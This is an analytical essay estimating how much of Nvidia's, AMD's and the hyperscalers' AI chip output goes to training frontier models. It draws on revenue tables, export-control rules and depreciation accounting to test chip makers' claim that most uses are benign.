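# How much of high-end AI chip output goes to training frontier models

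## The claim that advanced AI chips have mostly benign uses

AI accelerators are chips that do the calculations for AI in data centers. Nvidia, which makes the Blackwell and Rubin lines, is the dominant seller. Fortune (2025) put its share of the market for AI graphics processors at over 80%. AMD sells a rival line called Instinct, and Google and Amazon design their own chips, the TPU and the Trainium. Every leading AI model depends on such hardware. Some people who think these models are dangerous ask whether the companies that sell the chips are partly responsible.

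Those who defend the sellers often fall back on an old piece of reasoning about trade. A shop sells kitchen knives. Once in a long while somebody stabs a person with one, and nobody thinks of charging the shopkeeper, because nearly everyone who buys a knife wants to chop onions. For chips the argument runs like this:

1. Most uses of advanced AI chips are benign.
2. A seller is not answerable for the harmful use of a good whose uses are mostly benign.
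3. So the sellers of advanced AI chips are not answerable for harm that others do with them.

Premise 2 is a moral claim, and people can dispute it without knowing anything about chips. A rare harm may be so large that mostly benign use doesn't justify selling the chips. A seller who knows a customer's plans is also in a different moral position from one who doesn't, and Nvidia knows its main customers rather well. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jensen Huang* (2026), that American AI labs get the first chance to buy its new chips, and that Nvidia invests in them when they are short of money. Premise 1 is a claim about quantities, so its truth doesn't depend on these moral questions.

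### What the chips do

Nvidia built its early business on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that draw images by doing many similar calculations at the same time. Other work turned out to need the same kind of calculation, including simulating molecules, searching for oil and gas, and neural networks, the type of program behind modern AI. A gaming GPU drives a screen from inside one person's PC, while an accelerator usually drives no screen. The top accelerators have much faster memory, and fast links let thousands of them work on a single problem. Nvidia's two families still share much of their design, and programmers can write for both with the same software, CUDA.

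AI developers use accelerators for training and inference. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses chip sales abroad, describes training in its export rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Developers first write the model's structure as computer code, and at that stage its outputs are mostly meaningless. They then feed it large quantities of data while an optimization algorithm evaluates the outputs and adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, until the outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question, which may come from a paying customer or an employee of the company. Reinforcement learning counts as training but makes the distinction less clear, because the model has to produce many outputs to learn from.

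The final training run, which produces a released model, comes at the end of a long process. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list what a company pays for before that run: experiments at various scales, synthetic data (text or other material that a model generates for other models to learn from), tests of which ideas work, and models that are never released. "Development compute" is the computing power used for all of this and the final run, which covers everything a lab computes apart from serving its users.

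Frontier labs are the developers of the most capable models, usually listed as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Most of them are part of, or rent computing power from, the hyperscalers, a handful of companies with the largest data centers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, by some counts, Oracle).

### Nvidia's two versions of the claim

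Nvidia's executives make Premise 1 in two versions, and they don't always keep them apart.

One version of the claim is that GPUs do many kinds of work that have little to do with chatbots. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 blog post opposing proposals for remote off-switches in chips, lists CT scanners, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar, traffic management, casino machines and game consoles. Huang gave Patel more scientific examples, including quantum chemistry and fluid physics, and said that Nvidia would be very large even if AI did not exist.

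The other version of the claim accepts that the chips run AI but holds that AI is itself ordinary and useful. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, wrote in a statement the company published in January 2025 that companies and universities were using "mainstream AI" to advance healthcare, agriculture, manufacturing and education. In a second statement, quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Is Furious Over Biden Admin's Sweeping Tech Export Restrictions*, he called AI "ubiquitous and essential as electricity". Huang made the same comparison in 2026, after Patel argued that chips used to train and run models that are good at cyberattacks enable a kind of weapon. Huang answered that "you might as well say it to microprocessors and DRAMs" (DRAM is a computer's ordinary working memory), and then said the same of electricity.

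Checking the first version of the claim requires data on how much accelerator time goes to uses other than AI, and checking the second requires knowing what the AI is used for. Nvidia's list of devices isn't enough to check either version, because it gives no quantities and because the chip in a CT scanner or games console is a different product from the accelerators in data centers.

Huang's best-known comment on the subject similarly treats all Nvidia GPUs alike. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* quotes Huang's reply to a class at Stanford: "There are a billion people with Nvidia GPUs". He added that he recommends them to his own children and recommends atomic bombs to nobody. This is a fair point about Nvidia's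 products in general, but those billion people have gaming cards and laptops, not accelerators. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *AI Chip Owners* that hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power.

### The gaming-PC objection of January 2025

Nvidia made the same argument against the AI Diffusion rule, where it can be checked against the rule's text. The Biden administration announced the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. It required a license to export the fastest AI chips to any country and capped the amount that most countries could buy. Finkle objected that the government was seizing control of "technology that is already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware".

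This claim had some merit. The Bureau of Industry and Security sorted chips by total processing performance, a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of the numbers it handles. The worldwide requirement covered chips scoring 4,800 or more, and some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their area. At that point, the agency did not consider whether the chips were used for gaming. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions* predicted that the rule would affect two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and the new RTX 5090, but no cards below them.

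Even those two could qualify for an existing exception, which covered chips over the threshold unless their makers had "designed or marketed" them for data centers. The Bureau widened that exception to every destination except Macau, countries under a US arms embargo (including China) and companies headquartered in those places. Notebookcheck also reported exceptions for gaming GPUs. A shop in Poland or Brazil could therefore have kept importing the world's fastest gaming card without a license. The Bureau left its older, stricter rules for China in place. In a filing to investors about the rule that same day, Nvidia highlighted the B200 and GB200, both data-center products, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's SEC Filing Highlights U.S. AI Diffusion Rule's Impact on B200, GB200* (2025).

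Finkle had also complained, in the statement that HotHardware printed, about control of "everyday datacenter computers". This complaint deserves more consideration, since the rule did cover data-center computers. However, the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) exempted orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs from the license requirement and placed no restrictions on sales to 18 close allies. The Bureau set the yearly allowance for one buyer at a total score of 26.9 million, or about 15,800 per GPU, more than three times the threshold. Few hospitals or universities would want 1,700 such chips in a year. A large cloud company in a country outside the allied group might want more for benign reasons, and the country cap of about 50,000 GPUs through 2027 could have hurt its business. The Bureau offered such companies a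 way around the cap if they accepted security conditions. It consistently said its target was large training clusters, and it described the small-order allowance as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models".

The rule was never tested in practice. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the Commerce Department, which includes the Bureau, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The gaming argument shows that Nvidia's gaming cards have benign uses, which nobody had denied, but it shows very little about the chips in dispute. Data centers now bring in the great majority of Nvidia's revenue, so gaming is a poor guide to what the company mostly sells.

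### Three choices behind one percentage

Replacing "mostly" with a number means estimating what share of the chips goes to training frontier models. That estimate requires choosing a numerator, a denominator, and a unit to count in.

The share of chips used for "training frontier models" depends on which computing counts as training. The narrowest definition includes only final training runs, which is usually what people mean when they discuss the cost of training a model or legal thresholds for computing power. These runs are a small part of what a lab spends. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI used about $5 billion of compute for research and development in 2024, with roughly a tenth going to the final runs of released models. They found shares of about 12% and 23% for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. A wider definition includes all development compute. This seems the better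 one for judging a seller's responsibility, since a lab could not make a final run without earlier experiments, though it also counts basic research that may never contribute to a dangerous model. The widest definition includes everything a frontier lab runs, including the chips that answer customers' questions.

The denominator could be all computer chips, all GPUs, data-center accelerators, or only the newest generation of accelerators. Huang's remark about microprocessors implies a comparison with all chips, and his billion people are a count of GPU users. Neither helps someone judge the sale of accelerators, because benign uses of other chips don't show how accelerators are used. Whether to narrow the denominator further, to the newest generation, is harder to say. The labs are first in line for new chips, so their share of that generation may be high. But Huang told Patel in April 2026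 that developers had trained most of the models then current on Hopper, the generation of the H100, which Blackwell had already succeeded. Counting only the newest chips would miss the training done on older ones.

Counting chips by unit treats a modest accelerator and a very powerful one as equals. Counting dollars mixes in profit margins and works badly for Google's TPUs, because Google keeps many of them for its own use. Epoch AI instead counts computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of one Nvidia H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measures capacity, some of which may sit idle. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to waste more capacity than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so experiments'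 share of spending probably overstates their share of the calculations. Capacity still seems the right measure for judging sales, because the lab has taken the chip even if it sits idle between experiments.

The share also depends on whether the count covers the installed stock, meaning all chips in operation at a given date, or new output, meaning the chips that makers produce or deliver over some period. A lab that has only recently started buying in bulk will have a larger share of new output than of the stock. New output is closer to what a seller is doing now, but it includes chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI's figures mostly follow the date on which the chip maker books the revenue, and weeks or months can pass before the hardware runs. Delivery figures also do not identify who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, and Epoch AI assigns rented chips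 to the cloud company that owns them.

A made-up example shows how much the first two of these choices matter. Suppose a chip maker sells 1,000 accelerators and 10,000 gaming cards in a year, and frontier labs end up using 400 of the accelerators. The labs put half of those 400 into development, and a tenth of that half into final training runs. The tenth is about OpenAI's proportion, and the other numbers are invented to make the sums easy.

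| What counts as frontier training | Chips | Share of the 1,000 accelerators | Share of all 11,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 20 | 2% | 0.2% |
| All development compute | 200 | 20% | 1.8% |
| Everything the labs run | 400 | 40% | 3.6% |

The same sales can give a figure of 0.2% or 40%, so a defender of the chip maker and a critic could each quote one of these figures without lying.

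### Whether frontier training is the harmful use

All of this depends on counting frontier training as a harmful use, as the critics do. Many people reject that classification.

Critics point to what the models can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that experts across the US government thought advanced models could help untrained people make chemical or biological weapons, support powerful cyberattacks, and assist in mass surveillance. The bureau thought some of the risks, especially theft, were probably greatest at the frontier. Thieves who get a model's weights can copy them anywhere at once. Training also needs large clusters of chips in one place, so it is easier to monitor than most other computing. Patel gave the example of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic held back from public release in spring 2026. He said Anthropic reported finding thousands of serious vulnerabilities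 across every major operating system and browser.

Huang was delighted by the same model. He said that finding bugs is what AI is for, and that a world with capable AI will also have many AI systems whose job is to keep the others safe. Patel had described how Anthropic was giving American companies time with the model to repair their software, so the training run that produced a danger also produced a means of defense. The Bureau also conceded that the most advanced models, in the hands of buyers it had vetted, could widen access to healthcare and education and help with climate change. Someone who expects benefits that large and thinks the dangers are manageable will count frontier training as a benign use, which makes Premise 1 true almost regardless of how chips are divided among uses.

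In the same interview, Huang said that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of quite ordinary computing capacity. If he is right, the share of chips used to train a dangerous model may be tiny, which supports Premise 1. That would do little to reassure anyone worried about the model, because a low share is evidence of what most chips do but almost no evidence of how much harm the rest could cause.

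Chips that serve customers are even harder to classify. Most people who use a chatbot want help with an email or some code, which makes the chips that answer them seem harmless. The Bureau seems to have taken this view, since it put no new restrictions on foreigners' use of American models through apps and programming interfaces. Patel gave the reason for the opposite view. A model that can break into computers is much more dangerous in a million copies than in a thousand, and the number of copies depends on how many chips there are to run them. Income from customers also helps pay for the next round of training. Someone worried about the creation of dangerous models should therefore count development compute, while someone worried about their large-scale use has reason to count at least some of the serving compute too, perhaps the part that runs the most capable models for unvetted buyers.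 No company publishes a figure for that part.

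## What Nvidia's and AMD's revenue shows

Chip makers listed in the United States must report their sales every quarter and risk fines and lawsuits if the numbers are wrong, so their accounts are the strongest evidence of how much money is spent on accelerators. They are weaker evidence of how the chips are used, because a chip maker records who paid and how much, but learns only indirectly what the buyer did with the hardware.

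Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the third quarter of its fiscal 2027, the three months to 25 October 2026. That was about twice the figure of a year before. It booked $107.6 billion of this, or 93%, under Data Center. The breakdown in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts the remaining 7% under Edge Computing. The year-earlier column below comes from Nvidia, which has reworked its old results to fit its current categories.

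| Nvidia revenue, $ billion | Quarter to 26 October 2025 | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center | 51.2 | 107.6 | 110% |
| of which Hyperscale | 35.1 | 60.1 | 71% |
| of which AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise | 16.1 | 47.5 | 195% |
| Edge Computing | 5.8 | 8.2 | 42% |
| Total | 57.0 | 115.8 | 103% |

The Hyperscale category covers sales to the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. The AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise category covers sales to everyone else who builds AI data centers, including companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, manufacturers and governments.

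### Where the gaming figure went

In November 2025 Nvidia still published a separate figure for gaming. According to Nvidia's table, as reproduced by the investor site Boardroom Alpha, gaming brought in $4.27 billion (7.5% of revenue), workstation graphics $760 million, cars $592 million, and a leftover category of sales to computer makers $174 million.

Nvidia dropped all of these headings in its results for the quarter to April 2026. The old headings mostly sorted sales by product, and the new ones sort them by customer and by whether the chip sits in a data center. Colette Kress, the finance chief, told analysts that the new scheme better reflected what was driving growth, according to a transcript on the share-trading platform Moomoo. Nvidia defines Edge Computing as "devices for agentic and physical AI", by which it means PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and phone-network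 base stations.

The four old headings for the October 2025 quarter add up to $5,791 million, exactly what Nvidia now reports as Edge Computing for that quarter. Our World in Data made this comparison for the eight quarters that Nvidia has reported both ways and reached the same conclusion. Gaming is therefore part of the $8.2 billion and at most 7.1% of Nvidia's revenue.

Gaming's share is probably smaller. If gaming still made up 74% of the pool, as it did a year earlier, it would come to about $6 billion, or 5% of revenue. Even that may be too high. In Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, Kress attributed Edge Computing's growth in the July quarter to workstations and wrote that expensive memory had slowed consumer PC sales.

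Gaming used to be Nvidia's larger business. The figures for fiscal 2024 to 2026 in the next table come from *Segment Information*, a note to Nvidia's latest annual accounts. Those for fiscal 2022 and 2023 come from earlier annual reports.

| Fiscal year (ends in January) | Total, $ billion | Data Center | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.9 | 10.6 (39%) | 12.5 (46%) |
| 2023 | 27.0 | 15.0 (56%) | 9.1 (34%) |
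| 2024 | 60.9 | 47.5 (78%) | 10.4 (17%) |
| 2025 | 130.5 | 115.2 (88%) | 11.4 (9%) |
| 2026 | 215.9 | 193.7 (90%) | 16.0 (7%) |

In 2021, Nvidia could fairly be described as a graphics-card company with a promising sideline in AI. Its data-center revenue passed its gaming revenue in fiscal 2023, and ChatGPT came out toward the end of that fiscal year, in November 2022. Between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, gaming revenue grew by about 54%, while data-center revenue quadrupled.

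### Counting units, dollars and computing power

Comparing gaming GPUs with accelerators by units shipped or combined speed, rather than by revenue, requires some assumptions because Nvidia publishes neither figure. The example below uses the October 2026 quarter.

If Nvidia gets $400 for an average gaming GPU, the $6 billion estimated above for gaming comes to 15 million GPUs. On the export-control score described in the previous section, every gaming card below the top two scores under 4,800, compared with about 15,800 for an H100, so an ordinary card has less than a third of an H100's speed. This example assumes that the average card is a tenth as fast as an H100.

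The one useful hint about accelerator prices comes from Nvidia, which told investors in August that a single generation of its hardware at a planned site in Ohio would include about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, including a share of the networking and processors. That hardware is still years away, and today's systems probably cost a good deal less. At $54,000 each, $107.6 billion would buy 2 million accelerators. Each is counted here as 2.5 H100s, which is about right for a Blackwell.

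| October 2026 quarter | Gaming GPUs | Accelerators | Gaming's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 15 million | 2 million | 88% |
| Revenue | $6 billion | $107.6 billion | 5% |
| Peak computing power, in H100-equivalents | 1.5 million | 5 million | 23% |

The computing-power row is the least certain. Gaming's share drops to 13% if gaming cards are half as fast as assumed, and rises to about 36% if the lower Ohio price is used for the accelerators. Under any sensible assumptions, though, most of the GPUs that Nvidia sells go to people who play games, and they provide very little of its income.

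Gaming's share of the computing power is as high as 23% because accelerators in this example cost more than a hundred times as much as gaming cards but are only 25 times as fast at their peak. That share overstates how much useful AI computing gamers have. Much of the extra money pays for faster memory and links, which peak speed leaves out. Fifteen million gaming cards in separate homes also can't train a frontier model, and most of them are idle for most of the day.

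Revenue is also biased, but in the opposite direction, because Nvidia earns a higher margin on accelerators than on graphics cards. In its report to regulators for the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia (2026) divided its business into two segments, Compute & Networking, with an operating margin of 71%, and Graphics, with 49%. Graphics therefore accounted for 8% of revenue but nearly 14% of the costs that Nvidia assigned to the two segments. The cost share is a better measure of how much of Nvidia's work goes into graphics.

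### What "Data Center" contains

The 93% is the share of Nvidia's sales that goes into data centers, which includes several things besides accelerators. It is sometimes misquoted as the share that trains AI.

The largest part of Nvidia's Data Center revenue other than accelerators is networking, meaning the switches, cables and adapters that connect the chips. In fiscal 2026, Nvidia's annual accounts list $31.4 billion for networking, or 16% of Data Center revenue, and $162.4 billion for "compute". The quarterly table no longer has this split, but Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, gave it on the call for the April 2026 quarter, when networking made up about $15 billion of $75 billion. If networking was still a fifth of revenue in the October quarter, compute revenue that quarter was about $86 billion. It seems reasonable to include networking when judging what the chips are for, since customers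 buy it to make the accelerators work together, but it has to be excluded when counting chips.

Compute also includes ordinary processors. Nvidia now sells its Vera CPU on its own as well as alongside its GPUs, and Kress expects total CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028. Some Data Center revenue comes from products that Nvidia classes as graphics. In the October quarter, the Graphics segment, made up of GeForce cards and workstation GPUs, had revenue of $9.8 billion. That was more than all of Edge Computing, so at least $1.6 billion of Graphics products must have gone to Data Center customers. These may be workstation-class GPUs that companies put into servers for design work, rendering or small AI jobs, which would be some of the least worrying hardware in the category. They make up less than 2% of the category's revenue, unless a lot of Edge Computing's revenue falls outside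 Graphics.

Tom's Hardware reports that Vera Rubin, the platform that follows Blackwell, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, or about 19% of Nvidia's Data Center revenue. Most of the rest was presumably Blackwell. A lab could therefore have taken a large share of the Rubin chips and still accounted for a small share of Nvidia's sales.

Nvidia does not report separate revenue for training and inference, as Blackwood (2026) notes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, an article for the graphics-market researchers Jon Peddie Research. It could hardly separate the two precisely, because a customer can train a model on a Blackwell rack in the morning and serve chatbot users from it in the afternoon. Nvidia's executives have sometimes estimated the inference share when speaking to analysts and reporters, but those estimates do not appear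 in the accounts.

### Who pays Nvidia

Revenue by customer might be a better guide than revenue by product. If most of the money came from hospitals, universities and car makers, Premise 1 would be well supported, whatever the chips were called.

Kress made an argument of this kind in August, in response to people who think AI spending is a bubble. She told analysts that customers other than the hyperscalers "will represent roughly half of our data center business" (Fortune, 2026). Their share was 45% in the July quarter and 44% in the October one, so the claim is a slight exaggeration. The more serious problem is that the category includes chips that hyperscalers use. Kress's commentary credited its growth to "AI natives" (companies built around AI), enterprises and governments, and also to hyperscalers that rent capacity from AI clouds. Nvidia counts a chip under Hyperscale if a hyperscaler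 buys it, but under AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise if an AI cloud buys it and rents it to the same hyperscaler.

Nvidia also moved one unnamed company from AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise to Hyperscale during the July quarter, "due to a change in their business model", and revised its earlier figures to match. The difference between the old and revised figures puts that company's purchases at about $18 billion in fiscal 2026, or 9% of all Data Center revenue. Its quarterly purchases ranged from $0.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The reclassification cut the non-hyperscale share of the April 2026 quarter from 50% to 43% without changing what anyone bought or how they used it.

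Nvidia must also disclose how far it depends on big customers. It distinguishes direct customers, who buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, who buy Nvidia's products through a direct customer. In the July quarter, one direct customer accounted for 16% of total revenue, or some $15 billion. Over the half-year to July, three accounted for 16%, 15% and 13%, which makes 44% between them and about $78 billion. The trend is toward concentration:

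- In fiscal 2024, the only direct customer above a tenth of revenue accounted for 13%.
- In fiscal 2025, there were three, at 12%, 11% and 11%.
- In fiscal 2026, there were two, at 22% and 14%.

Some of these customers could be companies little known outside the industry, rather than Microsoft or Amazon. Nvidia sells directly to distributors and to manufacturers that assemble servers for others, as well as to cloud providers and AI model makers. Many of the assemblers are Taiwanese. Direct customers with headquarters in Taiwan paid Nvidia $27 billion in the July quarter, or 28% of its revenue, and Nvidia estimates that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of the Data Center revenue it booked to Taiwan in fiscal 2026. A server maker that accounts for 16% of Nvidia's revenue may be building for a dozen clients.

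Nvidia has to estimate its revenue from indirect customers, using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. It says a few of them each account for 10% or more of its revenue. The most relevant disclosure in the accounts is Nvidia's estimate that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed "a meaningful amount" of revenue in the quarter and the half-year by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers.

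Nvidia doesn't name the company, but OpenAI is the obvious candidate because it has long described itself in exactly those words. Nvidia gives percentages for its largest direct customers but calls this company's contribution only "meaningful," probably because it is hard to estimate. The lab rents computing time from clouds that serve many other clients with the same machines. Still, the disclosure shows that a single AI lab, which may never have bought directly from Nvidia, accounted for enough of Nvidia's sales that Nvidia thought investors should know.

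In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments at the Ohio campus that SB Energy is developing. OpenAI will lease the campus for 20 years, and with limited exceptions it will house only Nvidia's computers. The first buildings should be ready in fiscal 2029. Nvidia estimates one generation of hardware there at $150 billion to $200 billion, compared with $193.7 billion for all of its Data Center sales in fiscal 2026. Those sales will presumably be much larger by the late 2020s, so the comparison doesn't mean that OpenAI will soon make up most of Nvidia's business. The estimate also doesn't show how OpenAI will divide the campus between training models and serving users.

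In its results of November 2025, Nvidia (2025) announced that it would help build Solstice, the US Department of Energy's largest AI supercomputer, with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. South Korea's government and leading companies were to get more than 250,000 GPUs between them. These are large orders for ordinary purposes, the kind Huang has in mind when he lists what his chips do. The Ohio campus, for one lab, would hold about 15 times as many GPUs as Solstice.

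Nvidia sells some chips before they have a user. Under agreements introduced in mid-2026, AI clouds buy Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia promises to rent computing capacity back from them, typically for six years. The clouds can withdraw that capacity whenever another customer offers better terms. These promises totaled $36 billion at the end of July. Nvidia records the sale at the start, and the chips might eventually be used by a drug company, a frontier lab or Nvidia's own researchers.

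### AMD, and the chips that neither company sells

AMD's accounts are harder to use because its Data Center segment combines Instinct accelerators with EPYC processors, the CPUs used in ordinary servers, and AMD regularly reports only one revenue figure for the two together. For calendar 2024, AMD reported Data Center revenue of $12.6 billion out of a company total of $25.8 billion. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said that Instinct had contributed more than $5 billion. That is around 40% of the segment's revenue and a fifth of the company's. Most of the rest of the segment's revenue came from EPYC.

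AMD therefore differed from Nvidia as a seller in 2024. Its typical product was a processor for a PC, a server or a games console, and "general-purpose goods with mostly benign uses" described its sales as a whole quite well. That is some defense of AMD as a company, but not of its sales of Instinct AI chips. Nvidia could have made the same defense in fiscal 2022, when gaming was its largest source of revenue.

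AMD's Instinct revenue in 2024 was about 5% of Nvidia's data-center compute revenue over nearly the same twelve months, so including AMD barely changed the market total. AMD's share may have grown since. In October 2025 it agreed to supply OpenAI with six gigawatts of Instinct hardware over several years, with the first deliveries due in the second half of 2026. The deal would also make the Instinct business more dependent on one frontier lab than it was at first.

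The more important omission is Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. They bring no revenue to Nvidia or AMD, and much of their value never appears as a chip sale. Leaving them out could make an estimate of frontier training too low, because two frontier labs do a large part of their computing on hardware that Nvidia's $107.6 billion doesn't include. Google DeepMind trains its models on TPUs, and Anthropic uses both TPUs and Trainium.

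### Accelerators in the whole chip market

Sales figures can quantify Huang's comparison with microprocessors and DRAM. The US semiconductor industry's trade association put worldwide chip sales in 2024 at about $628 billion. Nvidia's data-center compute revenue was $102.2 billion in the fiscal year that nearly matches 2024, and AMD's accelerators brought in $5 billion, for a combined share of about 17%. The rest came from chips for phones, cars, PCs, washing machines, ordinary servers and other products.

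Frontier training is a very small share of the whole chip market. If labs used a fifth of all accelerators for development, as in the previous section's invented example, that would be about 3% of that market by value.

The 17% is too high in one respect, because Nvidia and AMD sell finished boards and systems whose prices include memory chips from firms such as SK hynix and Samsung, and the world total counts those memory sales too. More importantly, the figure is out of date. Nvidia's Data Center business took in nearly as much in the three months to October 2026 as in all of fiscal 2025, so the accelerators' share of the market must have risen a great deal since 2024 unless sales of all other chips have nearly quadrupled. Much higher memory prices have raised the value of those other chips, but it is implausible that they raised it by that much.

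## How the large cloud companies account for AI chips

Google and Amazon record what they spend on TPUs and Trainium chips, which Nvidia's revenue doesn't include. Like the other hyperscalers, they also know what the chips in their data centers are used for, but they publish little about it. US accounting rules require a company to report what it paid for its equipment and how quickly it writes off the cost, but not what the equipment computed.

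### One purchase through the books

Suppose a hyperscaler buys 100 accelerators for $5.4 million, at the rough price of $54,000 each used in the previous section. Because it expects to use the chips for years, it records them as property and equipment instead of counting the full price as an expense right away. Accountants call this capitalizing the chips, and the company reports the payment as capital spending. Once the chips are ready for use, the company deducts part of their price from its profit each year, a charge called depreciation, until it has written off the whole amount.

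The size of the charge depends on the chips' useful life, the number of years over which the company expects to use them. Each company picks its own figure, which its auditors then review. These are the lives in force at the start of 2025, with the charge each would produce on the 100 chips:

| Company | Useful life of servers | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6 years | $0.90 million |
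| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 6 years | $0.90 million |
| Amazon | 6 years, or 5 for some servers | $0.90 million or $1.08 million |
| Meta | 5.5 years | $0.98 million |

In January 2025, Amazon cut the useful life it assumes for some of its servers to five years, citing the faster pace of AI development. Meta lengthened its assumption to 5.5 years the same month. The two companies were buying similar machines, so the difference comes from judgment as much as engineering.

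Depreciation spreads a chip's cost evenly over its assumed useful life, regardless of what the chip is used for. A chip that trains a frontier model in its first year and answers customers' questions for the next five adds the same expense in each of the six years. A chip older than its assumed useful life adds no depreciation expense, even if it is still running. Total depreciation therefore doesn't show how many chips are in use or what they are used for.

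### The lines of the income statement

The company then divides the yearly charge among the lines of its income statement according to what the equipment was for. It puts the cost of delivering things that customers paid for under cost of revenue and the cost of developing new products under research and development, with small amounts going to sales and administration. That looks like a division between inference and training, but the line depends mostly on whose model it is. Going by how the companies describe these lines, the charge should fall as follows:

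| What the chips do | Owner | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic trains Claude on rented TPUs | Google | Cost of revenue |
| Google DeepMind trains Gemini | Google | Research and development |
| Gemini answers paying customers | Google | Cost of revenue |
| OpenAI trains a model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft | Cost of revenue |
| Anthropic trains Claude on Trainium | Amazon | Technology and infrastructure |
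| Amazon trains its own models | Amazon | Technology and infrastructure |

Google counts the cost of its chips as research when DeepMind trains Gemini on them, but groups it with the cost of running Gmail when Anthropic trains Claude on them, because Google is then selling a cloud service. Research and development costs also include computing unrelated to frontier models, such as experiments on ranking advertisements. Amazon's accounts are even harder to interpret, because its technology and infrastructure line combines research costs with the cost of the servers behind Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business.

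A new US accounting standard will require companies to disclose how much depreciation each expense line of the income statement includes, starting with annual reports for 2027. This will help a little, but the standard doesn't require companies to separate AI chips from other equipment, or training from inference.

### Rented chips and buildings

Large cloud companies also rent, and the accounting depends on the contract. A finance lease is close to a purchase, as when a company rents a building for most of its useful life. The company records an asset and a debt at the start, then depreciates the asset. Under an operating lease, it also records both, but it recognizes an equal rent expense each year. If it buys computing time without controlling particular machines, it records no asset and treats the bills as ordinary expenses.

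Epoch AI notes that Microsoft gets some of its computing power from AI clouds, and that Meta rents from Google and the AI cloud CoreWeave. A GPU that CoreWeave buys for such a deal always counts in CoreWeave's capital spending. If the customer treats the deal as a finance lease, the GPU may also count in the customer's capital spending, and an industry total would then include it twice.

Google now also sells complete TPU systems, and Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) lists those sales among the causes of Google Cloud's growth. Google accounts for a system it sells outright as a product, so the cost doesn't stay on its books as equipment. Anthropic has also taken TPUs on five-year equipment leases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Depending on the terms, Google might have to account for such a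 lease as a rental or as a sale.

Some of the largest commitments don't yet appear in capital-spending figures. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports from Alphabet's quarterly report to regulators that the company had $130.5 billion of data-center and energy leases that had not started and $924.4 billion of purchase commitments. Alphabet had also guaranteed $98.5 billion for other companies' data centers and power equipment. The purchase commitments cover electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, so they are a poor guide to future chip purchases.

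### Capital spending in 2026

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the three months to September 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*) and left its forecast for the year unchanged (TheWrap, 2026, *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*). Amazon's quarterly figure comes from an account of its investor call (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*), and Microsoft's figures come from 陆 (2026, *微软最新财报出炉*). Meta published its own figures in a press release (Meta, 2026).

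| Company | Capital spending, quarter to 30 September 2026 | Forecast for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $207.4 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four figures don't measure quite the same thing. Microsoft's includes assets it acquired under finance leases, while Meta's includes only the principal it repaid on such leases during the quarter. Amazon's is cash spending. Microsoft's financial year also starts in July, so its annual forecast may not cover the same months as the others.

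Much of the money doesn't buy AI chips. Most of Amazon's $220 billion is for AWS, but it also pays for robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025. Amazon (2026) attributes the rise in spending over the past twelve months primarily to AI, but doesn't divide the total between chips and buildings. Meta's latest release doesn't either. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors several times in 2025 that about 60% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and 40% to data centers and networking equipment.

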